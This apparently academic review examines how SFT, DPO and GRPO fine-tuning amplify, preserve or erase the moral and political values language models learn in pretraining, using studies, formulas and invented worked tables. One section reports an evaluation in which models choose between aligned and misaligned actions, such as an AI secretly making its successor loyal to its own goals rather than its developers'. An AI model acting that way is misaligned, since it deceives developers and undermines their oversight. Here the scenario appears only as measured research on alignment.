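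Liu and colleagues put three base models through five training paths. Every path began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model samples several answers to each question, here eight, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. With probability *p*, the reward went to answers that matched the first group, and otherwise to those that matched the second. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus.

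If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's answer, the agreement score is

Agr = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The amplification score is Agr − *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* − Agr when it is below. For example, suppose a hypothetical model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers is asked 100 questions, and gives the Democratic answer 86 times, the Republican answer 12 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 86 / 98 ≈ 0.88, so it has amplified the imbalance in its corpus by 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. The maximum possible score for this corpus is 0.30.

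The next table shows their amplification scores, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor completely one-sided. The highest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
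| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path showed amplification. The exception was Qwen with the education groups, trained with GRPO and then DPO. Amplification also persisted when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge examples to the opinion data for SFT.

On questions that training had not covered, 43 of the 45 scores were negative. The models still moved toward the larger group, mostly as its share of the corpus grew from 0.3 to 0.7, but by less than the mixture changed. These results are probably the better guide to moral questionnaires, since ordinary fine-tuning data seldom contains reworded questionnaire items.

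Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues counted only the model's most probable option, so a model that had learned a 70:30 mixture perfectly would be scored as choosing the majority answer every time. They therefore repeated the analysis with the probabilities of all the options. Amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear.

This check has a flaw of its own. The corpus contained only each group's most common answer, whereas the check compares the model with everything the group's members answered, and the two groups are often close. Say 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose "yes", and a model trained on the 70:30 mixture reproduces it exactly. The model is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, and the groups are 20 points apart. The formula for the check gives

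0.5 + (0.30 − 0.10) / (2 × 0.20) = 1

A model that copied its corpus faithfully would get the highest possible agreement score and appear to amplify the mixture by 0.30. Anyone who receives the model's top answer does see this amplification, but it does not show that the model's probabilities exaggerate the corpus.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, agreement mostly moved the wrong way, so that models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. The researchers infer that the models had learned preferences tied to the option numbers as well as opinions. A higher agreement score for these models therefore partly reflects response bias.

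### When a balanced corpus removes a preference

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and looked for the mixture of final-stage training data that would bring each one to 0.5. A second round of SFT brought every version to 0.5 with a mixture between 0.4 and 0.6. After DPO on a balanced corpus, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5.

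The training objectives explain the difference. Let *L* be the logarithm of the odds that a model gives answer A rather than answer B, and let *p* be the share of the data that favours A. The best fit to the data is

SFT: *L*_new = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

DPO: *L*_new = *L*_old + (1 / β) · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Only the second equation includes the model's old preference. With a balanced corpus the logarithm is zero, so DPO leaves a model that gives the Democratic answer 95 percent of the time at 95 percent, while SFT brings it down to 50 percent. The second equation also shows why DPO amplifies an imbalance in the data. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which multiplies the logarithm by ten, so a neutral model trained on a 60:40 mixture would give the majority answer about 98 percent of the time. Real training stops before the best fit, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect better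 than its size.

GRPO learns nothing from a question if all eight sampled answers are Democratic, because they earn the same reward and none beats the average. When models were trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. This GRPO training had no penalty for moving away from the starting point, so the result supports the idea that methods that learn from a model's own samples can preserve its stance without one.

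The two studies seem to disagree about preference optimization. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changes a model's values, while Liu and colleagues found that DPO can strongly amplify an imbalance. The DPO equation explains most of this difference. If preferred replies support immigration about as often as rejected ones do, the data is balanced on immigration, and the model keeps its stance from SFT. In Liu and colleagues' opinion experiments, every pair contrasted the answers of two groups, so any imbalance between the groups pushed the model in a consistent direction. When Bhatia and colleagues introduced such a contrast, DPO had large effects in their study too.

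The measures also differ. If a measure counts only the most probable option, a small change in probability changes the recorded answer when it crosses the 50% mark. The same change only slightly shifts an average of the stances in free-text replies.

Both studies suggest that SFT data largely determines the stances an assistant expresses, and that preference optimization keeps those stances unless the preferred and rejected responses consistently differ in the values they express. To interpret an assistant's moral profile, researchers would therefore want to know how often its SFT data contains praise for loyalty or obedience, but commercial developers seldom publish this data.

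### Sports teams and political views

Fine-tuning can also affect values that are absent from the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested this by training two copies of the assistant Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams. One copy learned from 98 examples that favoured teams from coastal states, and the other from 99 examples that favoured teams from the American South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both were then asked to rate nine political items, such as gay marriage and immigration, from 0 to 9.

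Both copies moved away from the original model in similar ways, with no partisan direction. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both copies sometimes gave it a 1. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain a rating of 1, some replies justified it, some gave 9 as the correct answer, and others described marriage equality as a basic human right.

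Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to voice opinions, which the original normally denied having, or that training may have made them less coherent. Both explanations fit the wider spread of their ratings. A third copy trained on favourite colours would show whether sport contributed to the change. As in Kamal and colleagues' experiments with neutral text, comparing only one copy with the original could have produced a result that was mistaken for evidence of a political effect.

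Liu and colleagues found that preferences can also spread through training data that contains no opinion questions, though more weakly and in a more orderly way. They had models with opposite preferences answer questions on common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. On average, the smaller models still resembled their teachers, with agreement scores 1 to 6 points apart on a 100-point scale. The teachers were 63 points apart on covered questions and 29 on the others. Even fine-tuning data without moral content may therefore pass on a little of the moral profile of the model that wrote it.

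### Neutral answers

The clearest change in *Value Drifts* was a rise in neutral replies, which could mean that the model's values had moved toward the middle or that it had become less willing to state them. To separate the two, researchers can report how often a model takes a side, and how often it supports the topic when it does. Here is an invented example:

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Takes a side | Support when taking a side |
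|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 80% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 80% |

Support has fallen by 0.32, which would count as a large drift, but among the model's answers that take a side, the lean is as strong as before.

The same distinction applies to the DPO result on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90 while neutrality fell by 0.85 and support by only 0.05. The model had been neutral in at least 85 percent of its replies before DPO, so the training mostly replaced neutrality with opposition, although Bhatia and colleagues describe such results as overriding the values from SFT.

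*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise in neutral answers in three other pairs of models. The researchers showed the models posts by politicians and asked in five ways whether the models supported each post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. They then measured how well the five answers agreed, with and without the neutral and unsure ones.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, only support and oppose |
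|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Each cell gives the figure for the base model first, then the figure for its fine-tuned version. Across all its answers, Gemma became much less consistent after fine-tuning, but the drop disappears when neutral and unsure answers are left out. The fine-tuned version was more likely to give a neutral answer to one wording and take a side on another. The last column may make the fine-tuned models look somewhat better than they are, because a model that takes sides less often may do so mainly on the easier posts.

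In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) concludes from direct evidence that assistants hold back on political questions by policy, not because they lack the capacity to answer. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants and scored separately whether each assistant took a position and what that position was. Every assistant went along with the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone, GPT agreed with every kind of user, and Claude answered 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else.

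The pizza question shows that the assistants can express opinions, but not that Gemma has an unstated view on abortion. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models have hidden leanings. Models in its role-play conversations often hedged, but their political positions changed little over four stages of pressure, and a closing debrief often exposed the values behind their earlier answers. However, researchers have no positions to compare when a model refuses every time.

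A rise in neutral answers is a real change in what a model does, but it should not count as a move toward moderate opinions. Restraint may itself reflect a value. For example, a teacher who won't discuss abortion with pupils may sincerely believe in impartiality. But that belief concerns how a teacher should behave, and pupils can't infer the teacher's opinion of abortion from it.

Moral questionnaires can miss a shift toward neutral answers or refusals after fine-tuning. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has no midpoint on its rating scale, and renormalizing the probabilities of the ratings discards refusals. If fine-tuning taught a model to decline nine times out of ten but didn't change its relative preferences among the ratings, its measured moral profile would stay the same.

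### The part played by pretraining

Neither main study isolates what pretraining contributed. Bhatia and colleagues measured their base models but left separating the effects of pretraining and post-training to future work. Liu and colleagues' base models gave no usable answers. Both studies varied the fine-tuning data much more systematically than the pretraining data. They used models from different families, but those families differ in more than their pretraining data.

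Such experiments can show that fine-tuning can set a model's stance on immigration, but not how much of an ordinary assistant's stance comes from fine-tuning. That also depends on the stance the base model already had and on how one-sided the fine-tuning data was. Ceron and colleagues' correlations for OLMo 3, which were already high before post-training, suggest that a good deal of the stance can come from the base model. To test this, researchers would need to give identical fine-tuning to base models with different pretraining corpora, such as talkie and its web twin, and check whether their answers still differ.

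## What fine-tuning leaves of the values learned in pretraining

When researchers say that a model's values "survive" fine-tuning, they can mean any of four things. The model's default answers may stay the same. A difference between two models may remain after both receive identical fine-tuning. The model may stop giving its old answers by default but still give them when a prompt asks for them. Or the patterns of internal activity that track moral content may remain, even if the model's answers change.

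Suppose one base model has learned from sermons and another from secular magazines, and their sanctity scores on the MFQ are 3.6 and 2.0. Both then go through the same fine-tuning. Here are three invented outcomes:

| | Sermon model | Magazine model | Sermon model, told to answer as a churchgoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Outcome A | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Outcome B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
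| Outcome C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In outcome A, both default scores have fallen, but the gap between them is still 1.6 points. In outcome B, the gap is gone, and the sermon model gives its old answers only when asked for them. In outcome C, it doesn't give them even when asked, though its internal activity may still differ between a story about a desecrated grave and one about a stolen bicycle. The magazine model's default score is the same as before in B and C. The fine-tuning data may have favoured the same answers, so the unchanged score doesn't prove that pretraining still determines it.

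When comparing two corpora, tracing values to pretraining (the seventh premise) mainly requires that the gap between the models remain after fine-tuning, as in outcome A. In outcome B or C, a researcher who tested only the fine-tuned assistants would conclude that training on sermons produces the same view of sanctity as training on magazines.

### Four corpora and one fine-tuning recipe

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave identical fine-tuning to models with deliberately different corpora, which neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues did. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The training text differed in the amount and kind of material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary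 text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, which described AI systems misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

Each test question described a situation facing an AI and gave two possible actions, one of which the researchers counted as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers and users would want. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers averaged the results over eight prompt formats, with the options in both orders. The last part of pretraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so even the base models had been trained on this format.

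All four models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs of replies. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions about situations that the synthetic documents covered. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Fine-tuned, no system prompt | Fine-tuned, system prompt "You are an AI assistant" |
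|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model with extra documents about well-behaved AIs was 35.5 percentage points below the ordinary one. Afterwards it was still 28.6 points below with a system prompt and 21.7 points below without one. The comparison with the system prompt is probably fairer, because the prompts for the base models also began by telling the model that it was an AI. By that measure, four fifths of the gap remained. The gap between the ordinary and the filtered model shrank from 13.8 points to 9.6 with the system prompt and 4.1 without it.

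The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action 6 points more often than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, but 8 to 14 points less often afterwards. Testing only the finished assistants would therefore give the wrong direction for the effect on the base model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. When they added such documents only in the last 9 percent of base training, the model still chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model after fine-tuning. It did so 67.2 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 44.6 percent afterwards without a system prompt, compared with 34.9 percent for the ordinary model.

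Each row of the table describes a single pretraining run, and the published error bars cover only variation between prompts. Readers also can't infer the cause of a low score after fine-tuning from the score alone. OLMo 3 7B, whose fine-tuning recipe the researchers largely copied, chose the misaligned action 13.6 percent of the time with the system prompt. That is close to the figure for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, though OLMo 3 was not trained on those documents.

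These questions measure how a model expects an AI to act, not moral foundations. The fine-tuning data also contained little relevant to them. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, rather than an AI deceiving people or seeking power. Differences in the care foundation might shrink more, because assistants' training data often deals with cruelty and harm.

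A personality test on the same models gives some reason to expect that. The base model whose pretraining text included documents about well-behaved AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary base model. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the pretraining text on such traits. Two fine-tuned models can therefore still differ on one test but score similarly on another, and nobody has yet shown which would happen on the MFQ.

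### What reward models inherit

Pretraining can also affect an assistant through the reward model that scores its replies, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

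Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The reversal provides the same kind of check as reverse-keyed items, since a reward model that merely favoured certain words would rank them high whichever question was asked.

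The researchers also used a dictionary of words for the five moral foundations, and only care passed the check. Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher as answers about the greatest thing, while Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher. But Gemma-based models also ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher as answers about the worst thing, and Llama-based models did the same with authority words, so those differences look less like values than a tendency to score certain words higher regardless of the question. For fairness, the result on the worst thing was inconclusive.

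Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama assistant and a Gemma assistant, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two on achievement and relationship words narrowed at first, but with one dataset it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 or more pairs of replies. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after that much training.

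The starting models had already been through Meta's and Google's post-training, which could have caused the gap. However, the base versions showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to the words, so pretraining is the more likely cause. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in corpus, so the experiment traces the preference to a base model but not to any particular text.

The researchers compared finished assistants too. They gave each possible answer the score

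½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*)

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. If "Love" has a probability of 0.6 under Gemma and 0.2 under Llama, it scores −0.44. A junk token whose probability is one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a much larger ratio, but it scores only 0.0000035, because neither model would ever use it. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models. Two companies' separate post-training had not removed it.

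A developer who trains a Llama assistant with a Gemma-based reward model may therefore be adding some influence from Gemma's pretraining corpus. The assistant's moral profile would then be hard to attribute to either model's corpus.

### A difference that appears late

Two models can also behave alike after SFT but behave differently after the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of an early checkpoint of the small model OLMo 2 1B on 500 million more tokens each. One copy got web pages, for example, and another got safety text, which combined harmful requests with unsafe replies and criticism of them. All copies then received identical SFT and DPO.

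After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy refused harmful requests about equally often. The same DPO training then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0, averaged over three fine-tuning seeds. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task unrelated to safety also lowered the web copy's refusal rate more than the safety copy's.

Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came first and another 500 million tokens of web text followed. The protection also shrank to about half a point when the starting checkpoint had already been trained on four trillion tokens. A short final stretch of safety text may therefore have little effect on a large commercial model.

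Refusing harmful requests isn't a moral foundation, and a copy trained on prose about values and AI governance showed no consistent protection. The result still matters for moral questionnaires because it shows that two corpora can affect a model differently even when scores after SFT are equal. Researchers would need to repeat the questionnaire after each later training stage.

### Getting the old answers back on request

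A fine-tuned model may still give its old answers when told to, even if it no longer gives them by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how far one-sided fine-tuning damages this ability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Their questions about everyday decisions covered six cultural contrasts, such as individual choice against duty to the group. For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, then tested both copies on questions not used in training.

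The researchers measured which answer the model gave by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed to, and whether it could recognize which side each answer belonged to. The table shows averages over 12 copies of Llama 3.1. The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the one-sided copies further on recognition questions alone.

| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
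|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Answers from both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50 percent is built into the method, because the researchers average over copies trained toward opposite sides. The second row counts a question only if the model follows both instructions, so 0.9 percent means the copies almost always chose the side they were trained toward, even when told to take the other.

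The fine-tuned models lost much less of their ability to take the untrained side when they wrote answers in their own words than when they chose from fixed answers. Their average score when told to take that side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The MFQ also uses fixed answers, so a researcher who gave it to a fine-tuned model with a conservative persona might conclude that the model could no longer express conservative views, even though it would still express them in an essay.

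The last column suggests that the untrained side could still be recovered after fine-tuning. Dierking and colleagues restored the ability to take either side without undoing most of the new default. But the recognition questions came with correct answers for both sides, so the copies may have learned the distinction again instead of recovering what they had learned before. The recognition and instruction prompts also had similar wording. After this training, seven of the 12 copies gave the two answer letters less than 20 percent of their probability in total. The other five gave them at least half, and still answered from both sides 95 percent of the time on average.

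Ordinary post-training is seldom this one-sided, but some disagreement in the data did not protect the model's default. In reinforcement learning at the strongest setting, Llama defaulted to the trained side on 93 percent of questions when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, and on 92 percent when none did. Gentler training did less damage. GPT-4.1 mini could still answer from both sides on more than 80 percent of questions when DPO kept it close to its starting point, but on under 25 percent when DPO let it move furthest.

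GPT-4.1 mini had already been trained as an assistant when the experiment began, so the study shows what further one-sided training can remove. It does not measure how much of a base model's range remains after ordinary post-training.

Even a prompt that brings back an old profile gives only weak evidence about the corpus. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that models often exaggerate when they play a political type. If the sermon model scores 3.6 when asked to answer as a churchgoer, that could be its default before fine-tuning or a stereotype that almost any model could produce. The magazine model should be given the same prompt, because if it also scores 3.6, the score cannot be attributed to the sermons.

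### Moral directions and attention heads

Yu and colleagues looked for survival inside the models. For each foundation, they assembled about 200 short scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and new ones written by GPT-5 mini, which people then checked. They ran each scenario through a model and recorded the internal activity at its last token, a long list of numbers *h*. At every layer of the network, the direction for loyalty is

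*v* = mean of *h* over loyalty scenarios − mean of *h* over comparison scenarios

The comparison scenarios involve other moral foundations or break only social conventions. The researchers scaled *v* to length 1, then scored each new text by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers in *v* and adding the products.

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, and their averages are (3, 1) for loyalty scenarios and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A new text with activity (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5, and one with (0.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second number has no effect on the score because its average was the same for both sets of scenarios.

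On labelled Reddit posts, the seven base models' scores for posts about a moral foundation differed from their scores for comparison posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The difference was typically largest for authority and smallest for loyalty.

Fine-tuning changed the distances differently across model families. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five distances fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. The researchers made this comparison at the layer where each base model had done best. This favours the base versions, so it may exaggerate the falls but cannot explain the rises. The researchers conclude that post-training selectively alters a moral structure that pretraining has already formed.

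Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found more continuity between seven base models and their fine-tuned versions when they studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They wrote pairs of phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, followed each with "is morally", and measured how much more probable approving words were than disapproving ones. They then reran the worse phrase with one head's output replaced by its output from the better phrase, and took the resulting change in this measure as that head's effect.

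A head's share is its effect divided by the total over all heads. The pattern of shares on moral phrases was very similar before and after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across the seven pairs of models.

This measure doesn't reflect the overall strength of the effects. Three heads with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and they keep those shares if every effect is halved. In Llama 3.2 1B, the total effect on moral phrases fell by 48 percent. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned models text without the usual chat format, so they could have missed changes that appear only in conversation.

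The two studies have one model in common, Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, all five foundations were less distinct in that model, but the heads' shares correlated at 0.94 with their values before fine-tuning. Both results can be right, because the first measures how clearly a subject shows up in the model's activity and the second measures which heads affect its verdict.

Liga and colleagues doubt, however, that these heads are specifically moral. In each model, they took the ten heads that had stood out most on moral phrases and tested them on new pairs, which five annotators had checked without knowing the intended categories. Some pairs were moral, and others were about prudence, manners (such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or evidence. The ten heads' share of the effect was the same on moral pairs as on the others (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the researchers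 left out the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to have preserved a general mechanism for evaluation. A model that praised obedience and one that praised rebellion could both use this mechanism, so its survival is not evidence that fine-tuning preserved either outlook.

### Representing a foundation without endorsing it

A model represents loyalty if its internal activity differs between texts that concern loyalty and texts that don't. It endorses loyalty, in the sense relevant to a moral profile, if it gives loyalty weight in its own judgments. The original vignettes behind Yu and colleagues' directions all describe violations, so their loyalty direction largely tracks text about disloyal acts. A model needs to recognize such acts whether it is trained on regimental histories or on satires of patriotism.

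Liga and colleagues' results also suggest that information about which standard is at stake contributes only a little to a model's verdict. When their models had to complete a sentence about what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81 to 92 percent of cases. The researchers then removed the direction associated with moral words from eight models' activity. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by only 2 to 11 percent.

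Yu and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence, because a push along a foundation's direction did change the MFQ-2 score, roughly as follows:

score = *s*₀ + *k* · ρ

where *s*₀ is the default score, ρ is the size of the push, and *k* is how strongly the answers respond to it. A large *k* shows that the direction affects the answers, but endorsement concerns *s*₀.

Suppose two models both have a *k* of 1.4 for loyalty, with default scores of 4.2 and 1.8. A push of 0.2 raises each score by 0.28, to 4.48 and 2.08. By this test they represent loyalty equally well, though one rates it far higher than the other. Fine-tuning could also lower a single model's default score from 4.2 to 1.8 without changing *k*. A study of its internal directions would then correctly find that the model still represents loyalty, even though it now rates loyalty much lower.

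Researchers could test endorsement more directly with pairs of phrases like those of Liga and colleagues. They could take models trained on different corpora and measure how strongly each prefers the loyal version of an act to the disloyal one, before and after fine-tuning. The existing pairs cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, so testing all five moral foundations would require new pairs for authority and sanctity.
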